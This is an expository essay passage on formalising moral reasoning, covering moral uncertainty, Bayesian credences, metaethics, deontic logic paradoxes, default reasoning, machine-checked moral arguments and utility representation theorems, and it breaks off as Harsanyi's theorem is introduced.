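# Formalising moral reasoning, and learning about values without ground truth

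## What formalising moral reasoning means, and what ground truth would be

Formalising moral reasoning means writing moral claims, and the inferences between them, in a notation with explicit rules. Logicians have built systems in which "it is obligatory that" works as an operator on sentences. Economists and philosophers have used numbers to represent how good outcomes are, and since about 2000 a growing literature has assigned probabilities to rival ethical theories. Formalisation also matters to engineers, because a machine that must act on people's values needs a way to represent and learn them.

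This work involves three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The first is whether a formal language can express moral claims. The second is whether a person can believe such claims to coherent degrees, fairly sure of one and nearly certain of another. The third is whether anything can correct those degrees when they are off. Someone can write "eating meat is wrong" in symbols without knowing how confident to be in it, and two people can hold opposite but coherent opinions about it all their lives.

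### A dinner and two theories

The running example comes from *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023). A diner chooses between a meat meal and a vegetarian one. The meat gives the diner 10 units of welfare, but raising and killing the animal reduces the animal's welfare by 100 units. The diner is considering two moral theories, which are general accounts of which acts are right or which outcomes are better. Theory A gives animal welfare the same weight as human welfare, while Theory B gives animal welfare no weight.

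| | Meal of meat | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | −90 | 0 |
| Theory B | +10 | 0 |

Each number is a choiceworthiness, the value a moral theory assigns to an option on that theory's own scale. Under theory A, the diner's 10 minus the animal's 100 gives −90, while under theory B only the diner's 10 counts. Putting both rows in one table suggests that the two theories share a unit, which is a large assumption that philosophers contest.

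The diner could know every relevant empirical fact, including how the farm operates, what the animal felt, and whether the order will cause one more animal to die, and still not know whether to believe A or B. This is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about the empirical facts that bear on them. More research on the nervous systems of pigs could show how much a pig suffers, but could not on its own show whether that suffering matters morally.

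### Writing a moral claim down

Philosophers who work with probability usually represent a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It will rain tomorrow" is the set of all the ways things might go that include rain tomorrow. In *Bayesian Variations*, a doctoral thesis on degrees of belief, Vallinder (2018) explains why this works badly for morality. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. If it is true at all, it is presumably true in every possible world, since a moral theory should also apply to how things might have been. The same goes for any other basic moral truth. All of these truths are therefore represented by the same set, the set of all worlds, and all the corresponding falsehoods by the empty set. Nobody could then be more confident in one basic moral truth than in another, which is absurd.

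Vallinder's remedy is to replace the worlds in the standard treatment with moral theories. The claim "this meal of meat is wrong" becomes the set of moral theories according to which it is wrong, which includes theory A but not theory B. "Not" then means the theories outside a set, "and" means the theories that two sets share, and "or" means the theories in at least one of them. Both very specific claims (this lie, told to this person, is permissible) and very general ones (utilitarianism is correct) can be represented this way.

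Vallinder takes the formal definition of a theory from the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List. In their framework, a theory contains a function that takes each choice situation and returns the permissible options. It also contains an account of the reasons, which specifies which properties of the options matter in that situation and how combinations of those properties rank against each other. This account is included because people expect a moral theory to explain why acts are permissible, which a list of permitted acts would not do. In the dinner case, the animal's welfare is one of the properties that matter under theory A but not under theory B.

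Formalising moral reasoning mostly helps people detect conflicts between their beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it is always wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, that this meal causes great suffering for a small pleasure, and that this meal is permissible. A few lines of logic show that the three beliefs cannot all be true. Logic cannot settle which one to give up, because rejecting the principle restores consistency just as well as rejecting the belief that the meal is permissible.

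### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that a claim is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Credences are coherent, in the usual sense, when they follow the rules of probability. No credence falls below 0, the claim that something or other happens gets 1, and the credences of claims that exclude each other add up. Vallinder's illustration is a person with credence 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.1 that it will snow. If it cannot do both, that person should have credence 0.4 that it will do one or the other. (Whether credences in moral claims should follow the same rules is a matter of argument. Nothing in the format forbids it.)

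Bayes' rule describes how a credence should move when evidence arrives. It needs two ingredients. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before the evidence comes in; where the hypothesis is a moral claim or theory, it is a normative prior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence actually observed. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule is

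P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) reads "the probability of H given E", and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow. In the evening her barometer drops. Her records show that it drops on 80% of evenings before a wet day and 20% of evenings before a dry one. The probability of rain and a drop is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of a dry day and a drop is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The overall probability of a drop is therefore 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, so her new credence in rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

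The equation is a theorem that follows in one step from the definition of conditional probability. Vallinder counts two norms as the core of traditional Bayesianism, and one of them is that when a rational person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. Unlike the theorem, this norm is open to dispute, and people do dispute it.

Two features of the example are important when the hypotheses are moral ones. First, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here four to one. If the barometer had dropped just as often before dry days as before rainy ones, her credence would have stayed at 0.3, however large the drop. Second, a forecaster who began with credence 0 in rain would have stayed at 0, since zero times anything is zero.

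The prior also has to come from somewhere. Vallinder asks the reader to imagine a "superbaby" with flawless logic and no experience. It would still need some credences to start from, because evidence can only revise existing credences. Bayesians disagree about how far rationality constrains that starting point. Some worry less about this because they think people with very different priors will come to agree if they keep receiving the same accurate evidence, but that reassurance depends on having accurate evidence.

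The 80% and the 20% came from a log of what the barometer did in the evening and whether it rained the next day. Without the record of rain, we could only have guessed the likelihoods to put into the formula.

### What the next day brings

The second column of that log contains ground truth, which is an independently checkable correct answer that can be used to score a learner's answers. The forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.63, and by the following night everyone knows whether it rained, an outcome neither she nor her rivals can influence. One simple way to score her is to square the difference between her probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She loses about 0.14 points if it rained and about 0.40 if it stayed dry. One day's score proves little, but her average after a thousand days will show whether she forecasts better than her rivals.

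Suppose the diner judges that ordering the meat meal is wrong. The next day, the diner may feel guilty for having ordered it, or relieved at having ordered the vegetarian meal instead. A friend may admire the choice, or a brother may ridicule it. In thirty years the law may have changed, and the diner's grandchildren may find the question quaint. Any of these could lead the diner to revise the judgement, but none of them is plainly what the judgement was about.

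Inputs of this kind are feedback signals, meaning inputs that prompt a learner to change its answers, whether or not they track a correct answer. Ground truth, where it exists, can supply feedback signals, but a learner can have plenty of feedback without it. Suppose the forecaster's only client is a hotel owner who complains whenever she predicts rain. If she learns from the complaints, she will predict sunshine every day. The complaints will stop, but her forecasts will be worthless, and anyone who compared them with the log of wet and dry days would see this within a few weeks.

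The diner has no such log. Guilt after a meal may be a response to something wrong, or it may come from an upbringing that would have produced it either way. The diner has no record of which meals were wrong, and so can't check whether guilt followed those meals more often than others. Philosophers disagree about whether guilt, intuition or anything else is evidence for a moral claim in the sense that Bayes' rule requires. Even those who think so must assume the likelihoods, which the forecaster could estimate by counting past cases.

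### What would count as being right

Ground truth requires both that a correct answer exists and that someone can check it independently. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the status of moral claims, bears mainly on whether a correct answer exists, and its main positions differ over what it would mean for a moral answer to be correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. On this view, the diner who judges the meal wrong is correct if the meal is wrong, much as someone who says a cat is black is correct if the cat is black. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

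The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* counts as an antirealist anyone who denies that there are moral facts independent of human opinion. Some antirealists, called error theorists, think that moral judgements are meant to be true but never are, as an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants. Others accept moral facts but hold that they depend on us. The entry illustrates this dependence with a diamond, which would still be made of carbon if everybody believed otherwise, but whose price of $1000 would change if everybody thought it worth more. On this second view, being right about the meal means matching whatever human attitudes or practices determine the moral facts.

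Non-cognitivism is also a form of antirealism, but unlike both of those views, it holds that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, not beliefs. The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is roughly equivalent to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice. Moral judgements then cannot be right in any robust sense, though they can still be right or mistaken in a weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* notes that many current non-cognitivists allow moral sentences to be true in a sense that involves no substantial property of truth. It also describes R. M. Hare's view that anyone who calls an act wrong must, to be consistent, call every relevantly similar act wrong. By that standard, someone who condemns other people for eating steak while enjoying an identical one has made a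 mistake, even if there are no moral facts.

Non-cognitivism raises a problem for credences as well as for correctness. If a moral judgement is not a belief, it is unclear what a degree of belief in it could be. Strength of disapproval could represent how sure a person is that an act is wrong, or how bad the act seems to them, but Vallinder reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith that it cannot represent both at once. A person can think murder much worse than theft, and can also be much more confident that murder is wrong than that abortion is, while holding that murder and abortion are equally wrong if both are wrong. More elaborate versions of non-cognitivism try to add a second scale. Vallinder does not settle whether they succeed, and his own results about moral probability assume that moral judgements are beliefs.

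Realists are not obviously better placed than anyone else to learn from ground truth. Realism implies that there is a correct answer about the meal, but not that anyone can check it. The entry on anti-realism adds that facts that do not depend on our minds are exactly the ones all of us could be mistaken about. By contrast, a person who held that goodness simply is whatever she approves of could check a claim about goodness by consulting her own approval. She would have something close to ground truth, but only by adopting a contested philosophical theory, and she has no ground truth for choosing that theory.

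The formalism is largely neutral between moral realism and antirealism. Hänni and Popper suggest that a realist can treat moral intuitions as readings of an objective moral domain, while an antirealist can treat them as readings of a person's underlying reflective preferences. They warn that the readings may be systematically wrong in either case. A forecaster who suspects her barometer is wrong can compare it with the rain, but we lack a similar check for moral intuitions.

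## Logics of obligation and the objection that morality has no fixed rules

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that deals with what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The philosopher Ernst Mally built an early system in 1926, but a technical flaw meant that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case. The subject became an established field after 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled obligation on necessity. Just as something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, an act is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often fail to do what they ought to.

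### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, appears in detail in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. It adds one operator, O, to the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". O(p) reads "it ought to be that p". Writing ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", it has three distinctive principles:

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
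- O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- If logic alone proves p, then O(p).

The last one looks strange, because nobody has a duty to ensure that it either rains or doesn't. Logicians keep it mostly because it gives the system the same mathematics as the well-studied logics of necessity, and few defend it on its merits.

The operator is defined using possible worlds. For any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world happens. O(p) is true in the given world if p is true in all of its acceptable worlds. The logic requires at least one acceptable world, which rules out conflicting obligations. If O(p) and O(¬p) were both true, p and ¬p would both be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

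Suppose theory A from the dinner example is correct, so the diner ought to order the vegetarian meal, but the diner orders the meat. The diner orders the vegetarian meal in every acceptable world, so the obligation holds in the actual world even though the diner violates it. If theory B is correct, the diner orders something else in some acceptable worlds, so there is no such obligation. The logic works the same way under both theories and cannot be used to choose between them.

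The ban on conflicts is open to doubt. Someone who promises one friend to attend a meeting and another to stay away seems to have two duties that nobody could fulfil together. In standard deontic logic, that description is a contradiction. Dropping the ban doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that in the logics that remain, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A conflict leaves no acceptable worlds, so every claim is trivially true in all of them.

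### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross noticed that an obligation to mail a letter seems to imply an odd second obligation, to mail the letter or burn it. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter".

1. m → (m or b). This is a truth of ordinary logic.
2. O(m → (m or b)). Truths of logic are obligatory.
3. O(m) → O(m or b). This follows from line 2 by the first principle above.
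4. O(m). This is the starting assumption.
5. O(m or b). This follows from lines 3 and 4.

If you ought to mail a letter, it follows in the logic that you ought to mail it or burn it, and you could apparently fulfil that second obligation by burning it. A defender of the logic can reply that this result is odd but harmless, because the duty to mail the letter still holds and anyone who burns it has done wrong.

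The same pattern of inference leads to a worse result in a case that Arthur Prior raised in 1958. Suppose a thief has robbed Smith, and it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, the victim of the robbery. "Jones helps Smith and a thief has robbed Smith" implies "a thief has robbed Smith". The steps that Ross used then lead to the false conclusion that it ought to be that a thief has robbed Smith. The problem seems to be that Jones's duty depends on the robbery having happened, whereas the formula makes the robbery part of what ought to happen.

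### Chisholm's four sentences

Many duties arise only when something has gone wrong. People who break a promise should apologise, and borrowers who return a book late should pay the fine. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm used a story about a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help, to show that standard deontic logic cannot handle them. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The first four lines are Chisholm's sentences, and the rest is the derivation.

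1. O(g). It ought to be that Jones goes.
2. O(g → t). It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. ¬g → O(¬t). If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. ¬g. Jones does not go.
5. O(g) → O(t). This follows from line 2 by the first principle.
6. O(t). This follows from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t). This follows from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬t). This follows from line 6 by the ban on conflicts.

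Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, yet the four sentences describe an ordinary situation. The likely cause is the different placement of O in lines 2 and 3. Changing either line to match the other removes the contradiction, but makes the changed line follow from another of the four. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is automatically true in every world where Jones goes. If line 2 becomes g → O(t), it follows from line 4, because in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Neither inference is valid in English. For example, we can't infer from Jones's obligation to go what he should tell his neighbours if he stays at home.

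According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the few points on which nearly all deontic logicians agree is that no combination of O with the ordinary "if" can express the sentence on line 3.

### Ranking the worlds, and what it costs

The most popular repair makes conditional obligation a basic notion with two places. O(q/p) reads "it ought to be that q, given p". On the account Bengt Hansson gave in 1969, worlds come in a ranking from better to worse, where standard deontic logic only sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. An unconditional duty is one that holds in the best worlds overall. For Jones, a suitable ranking would be this:

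| | Jones tells them he is coming | Jones does not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Jones goes | best | third |
| Jones stays at home | worst | second |

Jones goes in the best world overall, so he ought to go. He tells them in the best of the worlds where he goes, and doesn't tell them in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. All three duties hold without contradiction even if Jones stays at home.

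*Dyadic obligations* (2024), a paper on proof methods for these logics, lists two patterns of inference that people rely on as invalid on this approach. One is factual detachment, the step from "p" and "given p, it ought to be that q" to "it ought to be that q". Jones stays at home, and given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, but it does not follow that he ought not to tell them. On this approach he still has an unconditional duty to tell them, because he does so in the best world of all.

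Some logicians accept this, reasoning that Jones's failure to go doesn't excuse him from anything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* asks what use conditional duties are if we can never derive an unconditional duty from them.

Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer observe in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both factual detachment and deontic detachment, which infers "it ought to be that q" from "it ought to be that p" and "given p, it ought to be that q". Factual detachment also has implausible consequences. In an example from James Forrester (1984), a man is going to kill his mother for an inheritance, and if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. Since killing her gently implies killing her, the steps in Ross's paradox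 yield a duty to kill her.

A common compromise permits factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. The murderer can still put the knife down, so he has no duty to kill gently. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed an elaborate version with two unconditional oughts, one for what ideally ought to happen and one for what ought to happen given what the people involved have decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in this system someone who decides to break a promise acquires an actual duty to apologise and retains only an ideal duty to keep the promise. That makes duties too easy to escape, because the person could still change their mind and keep the promise.

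Other logicians have tried to solve the puzzle by tracking when each duty applies, but Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot found a version in which timing doesn't matter. In their version, there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs.

The other inference lost is strengthening the antecedent, the step from "given p, it ought to be that q" to "given p and r, it ought to be that q". Losing it altogether would make rules useless, because every real situation includes details the rule doesn't mention. John Horty, a philosopher and logician, illustrates the problem with three rules of table manners: you should not eat with your fingers, you should put your napkin on your lap, and you should eat asparagus with your fingers. At a dinner with asparagus, the napkin rule should still apply, but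 the rule against eating with your fingers should not. A child who has heard only the rule against eating with fingers should apply it to asparagus as well.

Horty doubted that a ranking of worlds could deliver this, because the ranking would imply that nobody ought to serve asparagus. People eat with their fingers in the best worlds with asparagus but not in the best worlds overall, so the best worlds overall contain no asparagus.

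*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) offers a repair that ranks worlds both by how good they are and by how normal they are. One obligation overrides another if its condition is narrower, the two cannot both be met, and it isn't merely advice for people who have already broken the other. The last requirement prevents "if you kill, kill gently" from overriding "do not kill". If the rule against eating with fingers has an exception for asparagus, a dinner where people eat asparagus with their fingers breaks no rule and is as good as a dinner without asparagus where people use cutlery. The normality ranking, which can treat asparagus as exceptional, is meant to keep the general rule in force despite its exception.

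### Can a command follow from another command?

All these systems treat "Jones ought to go" as a sentence that can be true in a world. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen questioned whether that makes sense. On the usual account, one sentence follows from others if it must be true when they are. If commands and norms are neither true nor false, as seems to be the case, nothing could follow from them. Yet the argument "Love your neighbour as yourself; love yourself; so love your neighbour" looks valid. The problem is especially pressing for the non-cognitivists of the previous section, who think moral judgements express attitudes.

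One reply distinguishes a norm from a report of a norm. A police officer who says "You may park here for an hour" can create a permission by saying it. A passer-by who says the same words is making a true or false report of a permission that already exists. Deontic logic could then be the logic of such reports. This suits traffic regulations better than morality, because a town has a written code for the reports to describe. It also fits standard deontic logic less well than it appears to, because a written code can have gaps where an act is not required, forbidden or expressly permitted, while standard deontic logic has a theorem that every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional.

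Georges Kalinowski held that norms have truth values. Hansen reports in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* that Kalinowski pointed out that people without philosophical training ordinarily call moral and legal norms true or false. This usage may be enough for logic, if logic needs only the thin sense of truth that many non-cognitivists accept, but it doesn't show that there are moral facts.

In 1990, Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino proposed to do logic without the notion of truth. *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) discusses their suggestion that "follows from" can be a basic notion, which rules of inference describe directly. This removes the dilemma but leaves open which rules are correct. Without truth, the main evidence for a rule is whether people find its results acceptable, as with the letter and the robbery.

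Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, is a more practical option. It takes facts as input and applies an explicit list of norms to produce obligations as output. The norms work like instructions in a procedure, so nobody has to decide whether they are true.

### Moral arguments in a proof assistant

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and van der Torre use to test theories of obligation. The framework uses a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Isabelle/HOL works in higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to define other logics inside it. Roughly, sentences become sets of possible worlds, and "ought" becomes an operation on such sets. Existing tools can then search for proofs and counterexamples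 in the deontic logic. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) defined Carmo and Jones's system this way and gave it its first theorem prover.

The most ambitious moral argument formalised in this way is Alan Gewirth's case for his Principle of Generic Consistency, a relative of the golden rule. Gewirth argued that an agent who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Freedom and well-being are necessary for pursuing any purpose, so she must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. She can base this claim only on being an agent, so consistency requires her to grant the same right to every other agent.

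David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded this argument in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), using a combination of logics that includes Carmo and Jones's. The main steps of the computer proof correspond to steps in Gewirth's text. Automated provers filled in the details and exposed some hidden issues in the argument, which the LogiKEy paper calls minor and reports as fixed.

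The encoding had to state as axioms several links that Gewirth's readers might pass over. One is that acting for a purpose involves taking it to be good. Another leads from what an agent must regard as good to what ought to be the case. The second is close to the step critics have attacked for decades, because someone can need a thing badly without having a right to it. The machine check confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. A critic who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one of the now explicit axioms.

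In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) examined a puzzle from Derek Parfit about the value of populations. Everyone in population A has a very good life. Population A+ has as many people at that level, plus others whose lives are less good but worth living. Population B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it has the same quality of life, slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Parent and Benzmüller took three plausible judgements as premises: A is better than B, A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+. They expressed "better" in terms of obligation, so "A is better than B" means that, given a choice between the two, A is permissible and B is forbidden.

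An automated prover confirmed that the three judgements are inconsistent if betterness between worlds is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without transitivity, a second tool produced a model with three worlds in which all three judgements hold. Some philosophers had proposed giving up transitivity entirely, but Parent and Benzmüller argue that it is enough to weaken it, requiring only that no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its starting point. Allowing transitivity to fail only where differences are too small to notice does not remove the contradiction. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether the encoding makes Parfit's conclusion more or less attractive.

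Logics of obligation also benefit from this kind of scrutiny. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported in 2017 that some of the conditions in Carmo and Jones's semantics conflict, and Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022. By 2025 Kjos-Hanssen had formalised work on deontic logic in Lean, another proof assistant. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites this collection of Lean files.

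Translating an argument into logic by hand is slow, and some researchers now use language models to do it. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model translate short arguments into a formal language for Isabelle/HOL to check. When a proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. Of the 103 test cases, 47 involved patterns typical of bioethics and the rest involved more general reasoning.

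In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat him. The explanation is that his refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but he is not competent, so the refusal isn't autonomous and only the reason to treat remains. In one of the logics, the step from "the refusal is not autonomous" to "the doctor ought to treat" couldn't be proved without a further premise connecting the two, which most readers would supply without noticing.

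GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%), despite that logic's paradoxes. One reason is that the models made more syntax errors in the two conditional logics. Another is that the test cases seem to have centred more on conflicting reasons and exceptions than on duties already broken. The percentage measures how often the system found a valid argument for the conclusion it was given. A model that can keep revising its premises until the proof succeeds could do the same for a bad moral conclusion.

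Models can also produce formulas that run but translate obligations badly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a language model, Gemma-4 31B, to extract moral dilemmas from text and encode them for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be satisfied at once. The instructions suggest encoding two clashing duties as "X" and "not X", which turns a duty to do X into a statement that X happens. Z3 can confirm that the two duties clash, but the encoding cannot represent someone who has a duty and neglects it, as Jones does.

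### The case against codifying morality

A computer can check moral reasoning only if someone has written down the moral premises. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules could capture the outlook of a person with good moral judgement. However carefully she formulated her principles, cases would come up in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the principles had never fully expressed what she thought.

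McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a person's moral judgements can be consistent without a rule behind them, even one she can't state. A pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6 by adding 2 has seen only finitely many examples, and no further rule guarantees that he will go on as we do after 1000. We rely on sharing a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Moral consistency could rest on a similar shared sense.

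This is a good reply to someone who insists that there must be a moral code, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The point about the series applies equally to arithmetic, which people have codified very successfully. The argument against moral codes therefore depends mainly on a prediction that new cases will keep producing exceptions.

Jonathan Dancy offers a more specific reason to expect exceptions. He holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. For example, the pleasure an event would give people is usually a reason to hold it, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public execution looks more like a reason not to hold one. If every feature can vary in this way, principles such as "pleasure always counts in favour" are false. Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on principles, a view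 called particularism.

A defender of principles could propose a narrower one, such as "pleasure in something innocent always counts in favour". Dancy's supporters can then look for a case in which innocent pleasure counts against an act. This exchange can go on for a long time, but Horty's answer doesn't depend on its outcome.

### Reasons that give way

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty treats reasons as the work of defaults, which are rules that support a conclusion unless something interferes. Take a case that deontic logicians trace back to Plato. I have promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, and at noon my child is choking and needs to go to hospital. I can't do both. There are two defaults:

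- Lunch default: if I promised to meet someone, meet them.
- Hospital default: if my child is choking, go to the hospital.

The hospital default has higher priority. A default is triggered when its condition holds, and the condition is then a reason for the conclusion. Here both defaults are triggered, so I have a reason to go to lunch and a reason to go to the hospital. One triggered default defeats another if it has higher priority and supports an incompatible conclusion. The hospital default defeats the lunch default, and nothing defeats the hospital default. So I ought to go to the hospital, and it does not follow that I ought to go to lunch.

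If the child had not been choking, only the lunch default would have been triggered, and I ought to have gone to lunch. Adding the fact that the child is choking removes that conclusion, which cannot happen in standard deontic logic. If I put both duties into that logic together with the fact that I can't fulfil both, I get a contradiction. Horty's treatment also keeps my promise as a reason, even though it was overridden, which fits the thought that I owe my friend an explanation.

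Horty also allows a reason to be excluded entirely, not just outweighed. In the case of the feverish patient, a patient's refusal normally triggers a default against treatment. A further default can exclude the first default when the patient is not competent, and the refusal then gives no reason at all against treatment. Priorities can also be the conclusions of defaults, so the theory can include rules about when one kind of reason should prevail over another.

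With these tools, a fixed list of rules can produce the behaviour Dancy describes. One default counts pleasure in favour of an event, a second excludes the first when the pleasure is in someone's death, and a third counts such pleasure against the event. Pleasure then counts for one event and against another. So holism alone doesn't show that morality lacks principles.

Default logic has trouble with duties that people break. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this objection to Daniel Bonevac's treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations, in which "if" sentences hold by default. If I break a promise, I have violated a duty, and the logic should not treat that duty as if a stronger one had defeated it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies defaults to a version of Chisholm's story in which a manager ought to review a budget, and requires obligations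 reached by default to be consistent with the facts. If the manager doesn't review the budget, that requirement seems to block the conclusion that she ought to have done so. A complete theory would have to distinguish duties that are violated from duties that are defeated by stronger ones.

In *Turning on Default Reasons*, the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge take up another objection to particularism, that it "flattens the moral landscape". If any feature could be a reason in some context, pain seems no more important to morality than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists answer that pain is a reason by default, while shoelace colour becomes one only in special circumstances. McKeever and Ridge argue that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to restore the difference in importance. They recommend giving up the assumption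 that just about anything can be a reason.

Some philosophers try to explain default reasons by what is normal. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that calling a reason normal doesn't settle how often it holds, which depends on how the world happens to be. A defender of principles can say the same things about default reasons as a particularist, so default reasons don't favour particularism.

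McKeever and Ridge also make a positive case for principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006). People with finite minds sometimes know what they ought to do. If the considerations that could overturn a moral judgement were endless and followed no pattern, it would be hard to see how anyone could have ruled them out. McKeever and Ridge conclude that we should expect to be able to state principles with manageable exceptions, and should try to do so. A follower of McDowell can reply that people recognise faces without being able to list what would change their minds, and that moral knowledge may be like that.

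That reply is hard to dismiss, because nobody has produced a list of defaults, exclusions and priorities that thoughtful people accept in every case. Horty's logic specifies how to reason from such a list, but not where its contents would come from or whether it would ever be finished. In the lunch example, the ranking of the hospital over the promise was an input. Still, the defender of principles doesn't need a finished list for logic to be useful. The diner can write down the principle "An animal's suffering counts against a meal unless something excludes it" now, test it against other beliefs, and amend it when an exception turns up.

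## Measuring value with numbers, and what impossibility theorems show

A logic of obligation can work with only a ranking of worlds from better to worse. The table in the running dinner example also specifies how far apart the two meals are under each theory. People can use such numbers to add up benefits or weigh a benefit against a risk, but only if the distances between the numbers mean something. A representation theorem proves that numbers can express any ranking that meets certain conditions. It also shows which features of those numbers carry information and which depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

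### Numbers from gambles

The best-known representation theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns rankings of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The ranking must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over along a chain of comparisons.
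- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a given chance of L is better than the same chance of M, provided the remaining probability goes to the same thing in both cases.

If a ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that better lotteries always have higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify that such numbers exist and are unique apart from the choice of scale.

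Suppose Ann is in pain and could receive a full dose of a painkiller, half a dose or none. Call the utility of no dose 0 and that of a full dose 1. By continuity, some chance of a full dose (with no dose otherwise) is exactly as good for her as half a dose for certain. If that chance is 40%, half a dose has utility 0.4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assigned 20 to no dose and 70 to a full dose, half a dose would come out at 40, and the ranking of lotteries would stay the same. The same holds whenever we multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This rescaling preserves only comparisons between differences. On both scales, for example, the step from no dose to half a dose is two thirds the size of the step from half a dose to a full one. We therefore can't meaningfully call one outcome "twice as good" as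 another, or compare Ann's 0.4 with somebody else's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used these utilities to argue that overall good is a sum of what is good for individuals. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his theorem for a fixed group of people with three premises:

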